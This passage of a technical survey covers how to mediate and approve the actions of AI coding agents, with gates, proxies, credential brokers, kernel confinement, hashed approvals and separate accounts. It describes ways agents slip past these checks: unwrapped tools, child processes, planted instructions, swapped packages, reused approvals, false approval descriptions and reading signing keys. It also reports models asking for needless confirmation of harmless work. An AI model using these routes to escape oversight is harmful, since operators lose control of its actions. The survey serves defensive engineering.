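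Every risky plan led to a leak. Khan acknowledges that the earlier tests made this almost certain, so the informative figure is how often models produce such plans. The overall rate was 18%, but it is probably lower in ordinary work, because Khan chose these three tasks for their tendency to produce risky plans. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks by other researchers, GPT-4o and a Claude model sent 71 groups of calls that contained a consequential action, and none of those groups also contained a harmless lookup.

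When a task needs two consequential actions, a model may send them together. On τ-bench, 9 of GPT-4o's 52 such groups contained at least two consequential actions. On five tasks that Khan wrote to require two, such as deploying a program and notifying people, it sent both together in all 500 runs. The billing agent's deployment and email fit this pattern. None of the tested models is among the newest, so current rates may differ, but the frameworks handle a given plan the same way whichever model wrote it.

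Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures. Some users reported that resumed runs repeated work, and others that cancelled runs kept going, but none reported an action that ran while someone was deciding whether to approve it. Evidence for that failure still comes only from Khan's own experiments.

### SoundGate

Khan argues that a framework that runs steps in parallel and pauses only one of them must either make every other effect wait, let some effects through during the pause, or require each effect to get permission from a component outside the schedule. Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is such a component. It runs as a separate program and connects to each tool through a 22-line Python wrapper. The wrapper submits each effect to the gate and performs it only if the gate returns "release".

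Each effect has an identity made up of the agent's run and a key, such as "deploy-214", which must stay the same if the framework repeats the step. The gate applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the effect.
2. If the gate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse it.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
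5. Otherwise, release it.

The customer email would now wait at the gate with the deployment if its wrapper marks it as needing approval. Lookups and other harmless steps can continue because they do not go through the gate.

With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. To check whether it obstructed ordinary work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench tasks in which a program approved every write immediately. The gate released all 20 writes that the agent attempted, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds each, not counting the time a person would take to decide. In a separate load test, the gate forced each decision to disk before answering, and the median delay was about 7 to 11 milliseconds.

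SoundGate does not save requests awaiting a decision, so a crash loses them and the tool has to submit them again. This is safe because the gate never released the effect, but an auditor reading the gate's log may find no sign that the agent made the request.

All these results depend on what Khan calls the complete-mediation contract, which requires every operation with an outside effect to wait for a release before it acts. Khan checked the gate's logic with several formal methods, which exposed two errors that ordinary tests had missed. The proofs cover the gate's decisions but cannot show that every tool requests a release. If a developer forgets to wrap the deployment tool, build 215 goes live without a request to the gate. The wrapper also specifies whether an effect needs approval, so a wrong setting can release a deployment that no person has seen. Khan excludes compromised wrappers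 from the guarantee.

### A proxy for tool calls

A proxy sits between the harness and the tools and forwards the calls it allows. If the tools accept connections only from the proxy, it is harder to skip than a callback, because a faulty harness cannot reach the tools directly.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a proxy called the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM). ARM checks every tool call before the call runs and every result before the model receives it, and it keeps its decisions in a hash-chained log. It also tracks where data came from and ranks the sources from least to most trusted: tool descriptions, tool outputs, user messages and the operator's instructions. Data with several sources gets the rank of the least trusted one. If the agent copies a recipient's address from an untrusted web page into an email, the email call inherits the page's low rank and the policy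 can block it.

ARM also records what a refusal may reveal. Suppose the agent tries to read a colleague's salary record and ARM refuses. The agent can now infer that a protected record exists, and could pass this on in a later email without having read the record. ARM therefore marks the next tool call after a refusal as possibly influenced by it, and the policy takes the mark into account. The rule is rough because nobody can inspect the model's reasoning to find out which later calls the refusal affected, so it can flag an unaffected call just because it came right after a refusal.

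In Chinaei's evaluation, ARM blocked all three constructed attacks, while a simpler version that tracked only the direct flow of data missed all three. Checking the policy took less than a millisecond per call. The three attacks show that the mechanism can work, but they are too few to estimate how often it fails or how many harmless calls it blocks.

ARM's claim to mediate every tool call rests on the assumption that the agent affects the outside world only through tool calls. This is reasonable for an office assistant with a short list of tools that each do one thing. But a coding agent usually has a shell, a tool that runs any command. When the agent calls it with "run the tests", the test program may start dozens of other programs, and ARM checks only the original call and the text that comes back. If one of the test scripts deploys build 215 with a credential from the workspace, ARM's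 log will have a complete and accurate entry for the test run but no entry for the deployment.

### A broker that alone holds the credentials

Once the deployment credential is out of the agent's reach, the hosting platform will reject any deployment command that script sends.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, give this job to a broker that combines the roles of trusted verifier and executor. A separate service first reviews a proposed change and issues a signed certificate that names the operation, its target and its parameters. When the agent asks to carry out the change, the broker checks the following:

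- The signature is genuine, and the request matches the certificate.
- The certificate is still within its validity period, and nobody has used it before.
- The firm has not updated its policy or revoked certificates since the review.
- The target has not changed in a way that would invalidate the review.
- The platform, or a proxy that every such request must pass through, can enforce the limits in the certificate.

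If all the checks pass, the broker obtains a short-lived credential limited to this one change, makes the change and signs a record of the result. It also signs a record of each refusal, which gives an auditor evidence of attempts as well as changes.

He and Yu say that this works only if the agent and its harness hold no lasting credentials for production and the platform rejects every identity except the broker's. These conditions are close to those of Lemma 1. The paper lists direct use of a lasting credential among the attacks the broker defends against, but the protection comes from the assumption that the agent has no such credential.

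The design does not cover emergency accounts, for which He and Yu require separate controls and audits. The broker's log therefore records only changes made through the agent's route.

The checks also stop some approved deployments from going ahead on the first attempt, though each rule is sensible for a production system. If the firm updates its policy after approving build 214, the certificate is out of date and the service has to review the deployment again. If the broker cannot reach the service that lists revocations, it refuses to act. After a crash, the broker treats a certificate as used unless it can prove that it had not yet attempted the change.

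### A restricted network route

To stop the agent from sending a customer file to an outside server, a firm can control the network connection. Khan uses two features of Linux to do this for SoundGate. One is a network namespace, which gives a group of programs a separate network. Khan puts the tools and the gate in a namespace that has no route to the outside. The other is a small program attached to the kernel, the core of the operating system. It leaves the normal network in place but blocks any connection from the tools to an address other than the gate's.

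Khan repeated the tests of the five Python frameworks inside the namespace. SoundGate still blocked every failure it had blocked before, and when a tool without a wrapper tried to connect to the outside, the kernel blocked the connection.

SoundGate also comes with a linter, a program that examines source code without running it. The linter looks for functions that the developer has registered as having outside effects and reports calls to them that bypass the wrapper. This catches simple oversights, but a clean report doesn't rule out a bypass. The linter can miss calls to functions chosen at run time and calls inside third-party packages, and it doesn't report calls to functions that nobody registered.

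The kernel's restriction gives stronger assurance than the linter because it does not depend on recognising the code. It blocks the connection whichever function, package or child process requests it. If the linter misses an unwrapped deployment tool, the tool works normally and nobody notices. Under the kernel's restriction, the same tool fails with an error the first time anyone uses it, which gives a developer a reason to investigate.

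This confinement also blocks approved deployments, since a confined tool cannot reach the hosting platform. An executor outside the confined area has to send the command after the gate releases it. The billing agent also needs a connection to its hosted model. Khan's confined tests avoided this problem by replacing the model with scripted steps. A real firm can leave the harness outside and confine only the tools, or allow a connection to the model's provider as an exception.

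Every exception weakens the restriction, because a network rule based on addresses that permits a service also permits its misuse. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) cites the incident among real-world attacks by coding agents.

A tool can still cause effects without using the network. It might write to a shared folder that another program deploys from, or pass a message to a program on the same machine. Khan tested an additional kernel restriction against these routes. Without it, an unwrapped test tool could write a file, open a local connection and create shared memory. The restriction blocked all three. A coding agent has to write files, so Khan also tested a rule that allows writing only within a designated work folder. Both network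 methods require Linux, and the firm has to set up the confinement for every tool process, which is their main drawback.

### System calls

Programs use requests called system calls to ask the kernel to open files, start other programs and make connections. A verifier that intercepts these calls can check what a tool's child processes do, including the test script that tries to deploy build 215.

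A verifier at the kernel can catch more than one at a tool proxy, but it needs extra information to judge what it catches. The proxy receives one call with a clear purpose, such as "deploy", and gets no information about the programs that the tool starts. The kernel receives thousands of requests from those programs, each to open a particular file or contact a particular address, with no indication of purpose. Installing a software package and sending a stolen password to a stranger can both begin with the same kind of connection.

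AgentBouncer, built by Joos and Pradel, supplies that information. When a tool makes a system call that involves files, programs or the network, the kernel holds the call and requests a decision from AgentBouncer. A fixed list of 60 rules settles most cases, such as reading a standard software library. Stored decisions from earlier in the same task settle most of the rest. For anything else, a language model judges whether the operation is necessary and whether it is safe, given the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for that call. Network traffic also passes through a proxy that decrypts web requests so the model can examine the full address and the content.

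The system's evaluation combined real software-repair tasks with 340 attacks. In a quarter of the attacks, the agent had a tool that worked as described but also secretly caused damage. One such tool checked that a patch was well formed and then deleted a system file. Nothing in the tool call or its output revealed the deletion.

| Defence | What it checks | Successful attacks, hidden in a tool | Successful attacks, all types | Tasks solved when not attacked |
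|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100% | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, with fixed rules | 89.4% | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 100% | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Tool calls, with a classifier | 12.9% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they occur | 50.6% | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they run | 7.1% | 10.6% | 72.9% |

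Of the three defences that check tool calls, two missed the hidden attacks, and LlamaGuard-Tool refused so many harmless calls that the agent could hardly work. AgentSentinel observes what programs actually do, but it stops them only afterwards, and in 24 attacks the full damage had already occurred.

AgentBouncer made about 28,000 decisions per task and needed the language model for only about eight of them. It added 47 seconds and $0.0036 in model fees to tasks that otherwise took about a minute. Without the fixed rules and stored decisions, the model would have needed more than 25 hours per task, according to the paper's calculations. When AgentBouncer ran without the model and refused everything outside the fixed rules, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8% of its tasks.

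Most of the 36 successful attacks involved operations that look harmless by themselves, such as reading a configuration file. The model also could not check what a program was writing to a file, and 5 of 20 attempts to add harmful commands to a shell's start-up file succeeded. In two cases, an earlier decision to allow a whole folder covered a file the model had never checked.

AgentBouncer relies on the kernel, the installed system programs and the harness for complete mediation. The harness supplies the tool call and the reason that the model reads, so a false account from it could make a harmful operation appear necessary. Even if every operation reaches AgentBouncer, a fallible language model makes the difficult decisions, and Joos and Pradel state that they offer no formal guarantee. An operation can also cause damage later on another machine. For example, if the agent edits a build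 script that another server runs at night, AgentBouncer checks the edit but has no control over that server.

### The boundary of an isolated machine

*Kairos* puts the entire agent, including its harness, inside a small virtual machine, and a monitor checks only what crosses the machine's boundary. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts written by the agent all reach the monitor as file changes or network requests, so the monitor does not have to trust the harness to report them. The monitor also decrypts web traffic, so if the agent deploys through a web request, the monitor can read the build number in it.

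*Kairos* can release an effect, refuse it, or postpone the decision. For example, the billing agent might follow an online guide and install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. The script may be useful or malicious, and it comes from a source that is untrusted under the policy. *Kairos* makes the change in a copy of the files that only the agent uses. If the script later tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks that request, and the reviewer, by default a language model, also discards the script.

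A network request is harder to postpone because nobody can take it back once it is sent. If the agent does not need the answer, *Kairos* holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. The harness might then log a successful reply to a request that the monitor later refuses. An auditor should therefore rely on the monitor's own trace, which records what it released and when.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material that agents read, *Kairos* reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. Agents completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with it and 82.7% without a defence. Under a strict version that refused everything the policy could not approve, they completed 42.7%. The checks added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request.

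*Kairos* guarantees that every outside effect goes through the monitor, even if the agent is hostile, but only under three assumptions. The monitored channels must be the only ones, the host and the monitor must work correctly, and the model's provider must not cooperate with the attacker. The third is needed because *Kairos* treats the connection to the provider as part of the agent and does not check it. If the billing agent reads a customer file into its prompt, the contents leave the firm's machine without the monitor deciding whether to allow it. A firm that has promised customers a record of every transfer would need to run the model inside the isolated machine or log the connection to the provider separately.

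The guarantee also covers only whether effects reach the monitor, not whether the monitor decides correctly. The monitor infers where data came from by comparing the values that enter and leave. The design assumes that the agent does not deliberately disguise these values, though a hostile agent might do so.

### Testing coverage

An operator can check the assumptions behind each placement with harmless test actions. These should run against a test server or a test copy of the billing service, with a separate record of what happened there.

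| Placement | Test | Sign of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Callback | Replace each tool with a version that only counts calls, then exercise retries, plug-ins and background jobs | The tool counts more calls than the callback |
| Approval gate | Request approval while a parallel step writes to a test log, then refuse, resume or cancel | An entry appears before the decision, after a refusal or cancellation, or twice |
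| Tool proxy | Stop the proxy and call each tool, then restart it and have an allowed tool start another program that leaves a mark | A tool still answers, or the mark has no entry of its own |
| Credential broker | List every identity that can deploy, and try a test deployment with each one available to the agent | The platform accepts any identity except the broker's |
| Network route | Contact the firm's own test server from inside, using each network protocol | The server receives anything that did not come through the gate |
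| System calls | Have a tool and its child processes attempt one forbidden test operation of each kind | An operation succeeds |
| Input-output boundary | Compare the monitor's trace with the host's own network and file records | The host's records contain an effect that is missing from the trace |

A test can also succeed for the wrong reason. If a forbidden connection fails because the test server is down, the result doesn't show whether the restriction works. The operator should first confirm that the same action works without the restriction, as Khan did with the file, local-connection and shared-memory tests. For the rule about work folders, Khan added a check that first forbade all writing and confirmed that a write failed, so that a computer whose kernel ignored the rule could not pass.

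These tests cover only the routes that somebody thought to try, and a later update to a tool, a credential or the network can open a new one. The firm should repeat the tests after such changes and keep comparing its log with the hosting platform's deployment history.

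## Checking that the approved action is the one that runs

The engineer approves build 214 at 14:00, and the executor deploys it at 14:10. If someone replaces the package file in between, customers get a program she never approved, even though the request went through the trusted verifier. The log still looks correct because it contains her approval, with the hash of the package she approved, followed by an entry for the deployment.

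The stored hash identifies the original package, but an executor that only checks whether "build 214" has an approval will find one and deploy the replacement. An auditor might discover the difference later by hashing the deployed package. To prevent the deployment, the executor has to hash the package it is about to run and compare the result with the stored hash.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found a fault in an early version of a system for agents that run commands. The system checked that the request matched the approval, but not that the file behind the request was unchanged. Jing tried seven ways of changing the action after approval, and two of them deleted a decoy file. Once the system also checked the file's bytes, none of the seven ran.

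Widely used software has similar faults. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined ten harnesses and frameworks and could measure this property in eight. In four of those eight, another component could change the action after approval. The researchers compare the problem with card and bank payments, where European rules tie the payer's confirmation code to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

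### The procedure for build 214

Kodathala and colleagues built ASU (Agent Step-Up), a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent and combines the roles of trusted verifier, approval controller and executor. The following steps apply its design to build 214 and add Jing's check on file contents:

1. The controller normalises the request, which means writing it in one fixed form. The form lists the tool, each argument with its type, the full path of the package, the target (production), the agent's identity and an expiry time. The controller refuses any argument that the deployment tool does not declare.
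2. It hashes the bytes of the package, adds that hash to the form, and hashes the whole form to get the action digest, *h*.
3. It shows the engineer a screen that it builds from the same form.
4. If she approves, her phone signs a digest of *h*, the approval's number and a random number that the controller never uses again.
5. When the agent asks to go ahead, the executor hashes the package and the form again and compares the result with *h*. It also checks the signature and the expiry time.
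6. It changes the approval's status from "approved" to "used" in a single step that no other program can interrupt.
7. The recorder seals an entry for the action, and the executor then deploys the package.
8. The recorder adds the platform's reply and the hash of the package that the executor sent.

If someone replaces the package at 14:05, the digest in step 5 differs from *h* and the executor refuses. The executor also refuses if the engineer approved a deployment to the test environment and the agent changes the target to production. The random number ties her signature to this approval, so the signature won't match an identical request tomorrow.

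If normalisation gives two spellings of the same path different forms, the executor refuses a legitimate deployment and the engineer has to approve it again. It is much worse if normalisation gives two different actions the same form, because her approval of one then also permits the other.

Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU's rules with Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols for any number of sessions. It proved that each approval leads to at most one execution and that every executed action matches the one the person approved. The second proof assumes that the person decides from the trusted part of the screen, that only they can register their phone, and that the screen shows the same action that the phone signs. The last assumption is necessary because a phone's passkey signs a digest without displaying the action it represents. When the researchers dropped any one of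 these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

### What the engineer sees

In many systems the agent writes the text of the approval request, so a manipulated agent can describe one action while requesting another. ASU's screen takes the action it shows from the normalised form and puts the agent's explanation in a closed box marked as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the screen on 609 pairs of a task and an attack from AgentDojo. The agent described each harmful call as the one the user wanted, and a program acting as the approver compared what it saw with the task. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the description and 3% of the time with ASU, where the successful attacks were actions that the policy allowed without approval. ASU's screen made no difference for an approver that accepted the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. Removing the explanation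 reduced the success rate for that approver from 54% to 5%.

They also used 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the trusted screen. With the trusted screen, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part in these experiments, so the results do not show how often an engineer would notice a false description. Attacks that relied on sending many requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver, despite ASU's limits on pending requests.

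Even an accurate screen describes only one action. The engineer might allow the agent to copy customer records into a test folder on Monday and to publish that folder on Tuesday. Each action could be acceptable alone, but together they release the records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a review screen that shows what the pending action would complete when combined with earlier ones. Reviewers who used it approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than reviewers who read the same evidence as a log, although the study was too small to confirm the difference in approvals.

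### The gap between the check and the run

In step 5 the executor reads the package to hash it, and in step 7 it reads the package again to send it to the hosting platform. If a program replaces the file between the two reads, the executor hashes one version and deploys another. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Running the steps faster shortens the gap but does not remove it.

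To close the gap, the controller can copy the package before step 2 to a folder that only the controller can write to. It then hashes the copy, and the executor deploys that copy. The agent can keep editing the original in its workspace without affecting the deployment. Recomputing the hash is still useful because it detects a damaged copy or a mistake in the folder's permissions.

ASU protects the arguments in the same way. It stores their normalised form when the request arrives and later executes that stored form. The agent only has to return the approval's number, and ASU refuses if the agent also sends different arguments. In the researchers' tests, substituting another action after approval always succeeded when the approval did not name the action, and never succeeded against ASU. They expected this result because ASU does not use the substituted arguments. But storing a file's path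 does not preserve the file's contents, so for a deployment the controller has to keep the package itself.

An approval can also become invalid while the action stays the same. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve payouts below $5,000. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which requires a senior reviewer. The payment still matches its approval, so comparing hashes would not stop it.

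Their system stores the facts, the policy version and the authority that each approval relied on. When a new event changes one of these, the system withdraws permission to act and decides again. The old approval stays invalid even if the value later changes back. The system must also process the final check and the action in sequence with incoming events, or a relevant event could arrive between them. For build 214, the test runner might report at 14:05 that it had tested the wrong version. The executor should then refuse to act even though the package is unchanged, but it can do so only if the report has reached the system by then.

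In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the system identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It stopped 14 of the approved actions before they took effect and compensated for the other afterward. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so it was certain to miss all 15.

### Using one approval twice

Suppose build 214 turns out to charge customers twice, and the firm replaces it with build 216. If the approval for build 214 still works, a delayed retry could redeploy the faulty build, and every hash would match. Marking the approval as used prevents this immediately, while an expiry time prevents it only once that time has passed.

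The executor should mark the approval as used before it acts. If it waited until afterwards, a crash just after the deployment could leave the approval available for another deployment. Jing has the executor record the use itself, so a failure in the later step that closes the case cannot make the approval reusable.

Single-use tokens are not enough if the agent can obtain a second token for the same approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with permission to transfer $500 once. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost on the network, so the agent asks again. If the system records only which tokens have been used, it issues a new one, and the $500 is sent twice.

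They tested how often agents repeat a request in this way, using 10,152 runs with three families of models. After an uncertain result, the agent proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of cases. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost and 46% after a timeout. These were ordinary retries and did not require a hostile agent.

Their system, CapLease, keeps a lasting record for each combination of an action and a person's confirmation, along with the number of uses she allowed. A repeated request returns the existing record instead of creating a new one. Each permitted use goes through three states:

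- "Issued" means that the use is available.
- "Prepared" means that the executor has claimed it and may have started the action.
- "Committed" means that the receiving service has confirmed the result.

If the executor crashes in the prepared state, it retries with the same idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. The service then returns its earlier answer instead of transferring the money again. CapLease computes the key from the record number, the use number and the tool name, so a retry always produces the same key.

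CapLease prevented every duplicate in the tests, including 12,000 tests in which the researchers stopped and restarted processes. A version that kept the whole authorization on a server did equally well, which suggests that the lasting record matters more than the format of the token. Both versions need the receiving service to recognize the key, and some actions happened twice when the researchers used a service that ignored it. The hosting platform would therefore have to support such keys, or the executor would have to check which build the platform is running before retrying.

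### Testing byte checks and single-use approvals

Jing divided the work among four roles. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person, an executor checks the approval again and runs the action, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. Jing tested the system on 313 cases:

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 54 |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 |
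| Dangerous operations in a disguised form | 122 |
| Changes after approval and misuse of approvals | 31 |
| Faults, such as a missing policy file | 32 |

Jing compared eight variants, from direct execution without checks to the full system inside an operating-system sandbox. Most neighbouring variants differ in several ways, which makes it hard to attribute a result to one mechanism, but two differ only in whether the system hashes the file again before running it. Adding this check raised the number of blocked cases from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%) of the 31 that involved changes after approval or misused approvals. The check did not affect the disguised operations, of which 30.8% succeeded in both variants, because their danger did not come from a later change to a file.

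Making approvals single-use raised the share of blocked replays from 77.8% to 100%. Jing discovered that approvals could be reused only by trying one a second time. The case had looked like another pass in the ordinary results.

Jing designed the cases and repaired the system after seeing which ones failed. The 100% result therefore shows that the repair works on those replays, but other kinds of replay might still succeed. All the tests ran on one Windows computer.

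### Telling the model to ask first

A simpler method is to tell the model to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra and asked each to judge 150 of the cases five times. Of the 447 readable answers about openly dangerous operations, Jing counted 349 (78.1%) as permitting the operation.

The 78.1% figure includes every answer in which the model asked for confirmation. Jing assumed that the agent would then approve its own request, as it might in a system with no separate approver. But a model that asks has followed the instruction, and an engineer could still refuse the request. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often these models would ignore the instruction when a person is available to answer.

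The models also behaved differently. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright and often treated the words "please execute this" as permission. The other two sometimes asked for confirmation of harmless work, Claude Opus 5 in 28% of calls and DeepSeek's model in 62.7%. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, the five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, so a firm could not rely on one of these models to give the same answer about build 214 twice. The policy gate always gives the same answer for the same action and policy, although that answer can be wrong.

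The baseline used a separate sample and judged each case five times, while the full system judged each of the 313 cases once, so Jing treats comparisons between the two as only a general indication.

### When the approved file loads others

Hashing the approved file can miss a change in what the action does. Suppose the engineer approves a deployment script instead of a finished package. The script runs Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from descriptions in text files. One of those files lists what the billing service may access. If someone edits that file after the approval, the script's hash stays the same but the deployment gives the service different permissions.

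In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) defines a run's authority set as all the repository files the run is configured to read. Hossen examined 5,251 commits (saved versions of a project) from 20 public repositories. In each repository, Hossen chose one file that a person might be asked to approve and traced the others it led to. Of the 542 commits that changed a file in the set, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. These were ordinary edits, not attacks. The percentage is uncertain because three repositories account for 203 of the 296 commits, and resampling the repositories gives a range of about 36% to 71%.

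Hossen made such edits in local copies of two repositories. One gave a deployed service permission to write to a storage area, and the other reduced the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. The approved file's hash stayed the same both times, and only a check on the whole set caught the edits.

For an approval that should stay valid while the project changes, covering more files means asking the engineer more often:

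| What the approval covers | Commits after which she must approve again | Relevant commits missed |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the command | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| The complete authority set | 542 | 0 |
| The whole repository | 5,251 | 0 |

If an approval covers the authority set, about one commit in ten requires a new approval. The rate varied by project type, from 20 of 1,034 commits for policy files to 131 of 277 for reusable build steps.

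The agent seems a natural choice to list the files, since it has read the repository. Hossen tested this with Codex CLI running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 62 usable runs over four tasks, the agents computed the hash correctly 61 times, and 59 of their records covered every file that Hossen had identified. Of those 59, 24 matched the set exactly and 35 included extra files. The only harm from extra files is unnecessary requests for approval.

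More seriously, 16 runs for the same Terraform deployment produced five different sets of files. Two of Claude Code's records covered five workflow files and none of the 42 Terraform files, so a checker relying on them would have accepted any change to the cloud resources. Both were as well formed as the complete records, and their hashes were correct.

A checker can recompute the hash of the files on a list, but it cannot tell from the hash whether the list is complete. If the agent supplies the list, it decides which later changes the checker can detect, and a mistaken or manipulated agent can leave out the file that matters. The agents also could not reliably say when one file was not enough. They said it was not enough in 44 of the 48 runs where that was true, but also in 15 of the 16 runs where one file was sufficient.

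Hossen therefore recommends treating the agent's list as a proposal and checking it against another source. Some tools record their own inputs. Terraform, for example, can save a plan that contains the configuration it read, and then carry out that plan. A project can also keep a reviewed list of the files, or the approval can cover whole folders. Listing the files by hand is difficult, and a closer audit changed 22 of the 30 sets that Hossen first assembled.

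For a single deployment like build 214, the firm can avoid most of this work by having the engineer approve one commit and the executor run from a protected copy of it. An authority set is more useful for standing permissions, such as allowing the agent to deploy to the test environment all month. Neither method covers inputs a run reads from outside the repository, such as downloaded packages, which need their own checks.

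### CATP's signed receipts

*CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system that lets an auditor check later which action a decision covered and which policy it applied. It works with Claude Code and Codex through a callback in the harness. The callback normalises the action, applies the policy and writes its decision to a hash-chained log, together with hashes of the action and the policy. It allows the action only after the record is safely on disk, and blocks it if the write fails.

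CATP can later issue a signed receipt for one of these decisions. The receipt repeats the main fields of the log entry and contains the hash of an exported file. That file holds the full normalised action and the log up to that entry. An auditor with the signer's public key can check all of this without access to the firm's computer.

A receipt can have a valid signature and still disagree with the log. Zhou tested the checking program on 13 cases, all with valid signatures. It got eight right but wrongly accepted five receipts in which the decision, the tool, the reason, the rule or the time differed from the log entry. A receipt could therefore show "allow" for an action that the log recorded as refused. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the program handled all 13 cases correctly.

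A comparison cannot detect a difference that normalisation has removed. For Codex, CATP joins the parts of a command with spaces, so a command with the single argument "a b" gets the same hash as one with two arguments, "a" and "b", although the two commands can do different things. Zhou demonstrated this with artificial inputs and does not claim that Codex currently produces them. ASU avoids the problem by keeping the arguments separate.

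The callback added about 85 milliseconds to each tool call, and checking a receipt took about 174 milliseconds. In eight scripted tests with the real harnesses, every allowed action ran and no refused action did. The tests covered shell commands and file edits, but not every way an agent could act.

Zhou acknowledges that a receipt cannot prove that the host was honest or that it did things in the stated order. An attacker who controls the computer and the signing key could deploy build 215 first, then write an "allow" entry with an earlier time and sign a receipt for it that would pass every check. CATP also depends on the harness, as any callback does.

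Records from other parties can provide some evidence that the approval came before the deployment. If a customer received, at 14:05, a head digest covering the approval entry, and the hosting platform dates the deployment to 14:10, the entry existed before the deployment. The platform could also sign a receipt, as in the protocol that Figuera proposes, giving the deployment time and a hash of the package it received. The auditor could then compare that hash with the one the engineer approved.

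## Keeping the agent out of the approval controller's processes and files

The approval controller is an ordinary program that keeps its policy and signing key in ordinary files. If the coding agent can change that program or those files, it can get build 215 deployed without breaking any cryptography. It could remove the rule that requires approval, or use the key to sign an approval the engineer never gave, and every later hash and signature would match.

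### Sharing a process or a user account

All the code in one process shares the same memory, so when the approval check is a callback inside the harness, any plug-in the harness loads can replace the check or change the policy it has already read. Dai and colleagues used this kind of access to falsify aider's record by intercepting one function inside the harness.

Moving the controller into its own process does little to protect it if the agent runs under the same user account. Linux attaches a user ID to every process and file, and grants or denies most access requests by comparing these IDs. If the engineer starts both the agent and the controller from her own account, any shell command the agent runs can read the signing key, edit the policy, or stop the controller and start an altered copy. Marking the files read-only doesn't prevent this, because their owner can make them writable again.

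The agent might also read the key from the controller's memory, through the interface that debuggers use. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page describes this as a weakness of Linux: a user can examine the memory and running state of all their own processes, so an attacker who compromises one application can extract credentials from the others. Yama is an optional kernel module that narrows this access. Its main setting has four levels, which memzero's *ptrace_scope* lists:

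| Level | Who may attach to a running process |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone the ordinary rules allow |
| 1 | Its parent and earlier ancestors, a process with a special tracing privilege, or a process that the target has named |
| 2 | Only a process with the tracing privilege |
| 3 | Nobody |

At Yama's level 1, a harness that starts the controller can still read the controller's memory because it is the parent process. No level protects the key file on disk. Yama is therefore useful alongside separate accounts but cannot replace them.

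### Four accounts for the billing service

On a single Linux machine, the firm could divide the work as follows. The trusted verifier runs as part of the approval controller here.

| Component | Account | Files it can read | Files it can write | Keys it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, harness and tools | agent | The workspace and its own programs | The workspace and a temporary folder | The access key for the model provider |
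| Approval controller | control | The policy, requests, approvals and protected package copies | Requests, approvals and protected package copies | The key that signs approvals |
| Executor | deploy | Approvals, protected package copies and the controller's public key | Its list of used approvals | The deployment credential |
| Recorder | record | The log | The log, only by adding to its end | The key that signs log entries |

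The administrator account, root, owns the programs, the policy and the files that start each service. None of the four accounts has administrator rights or can write to any of these. The agent's account is also separate from the engineer's, because an agent running under her account could use anything she can, including the session in which she answers approval requests.

Keeping the other three accounts separate limits the damage from a fault in any one of them. An intruder who takes over the controller can sign false approvals, but has no deployment credential and must go through the executor, which has each deployment recorded. An intruder in the recorder can write false entries but cannot deploy. An intruder in the executor is the most dangerous, because they can deploy build 215 directly. They still cannot sign an approval for it, so the hosting platform's history will show a deployment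 that no approval covers.

The components need to exchange messages that the agent cannot forge. On Linux they can use Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. When a program connects, the kernel gives its user ID to the program at the other end. The sender cannot choose this ID, as it could a name written in the message. The recorder can therefore accept "build 214 is running" as a result only from the executor's account, and label anything from the agent's account as the agent's claim.

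If the agent sends the controller only the package's file path, the controller opens that path with its own rights, which are wider than the agent's. A link in the workspace could point to a file that the agent is not allowed to read, and the controller would copy that file for it. It is safer for the agent to open the package itself and send the contents through the socket, so that the agent's own permissions apply.

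### Replacing a file without writing to it

A common mistake is to protect the policy file but not the folder that holds it. On Linux, a folder is a list of names and the files they refer to. Deleting or renaming a file changes this list, not the file's contents, so the kernel checks for write access to the folder rather than the file.

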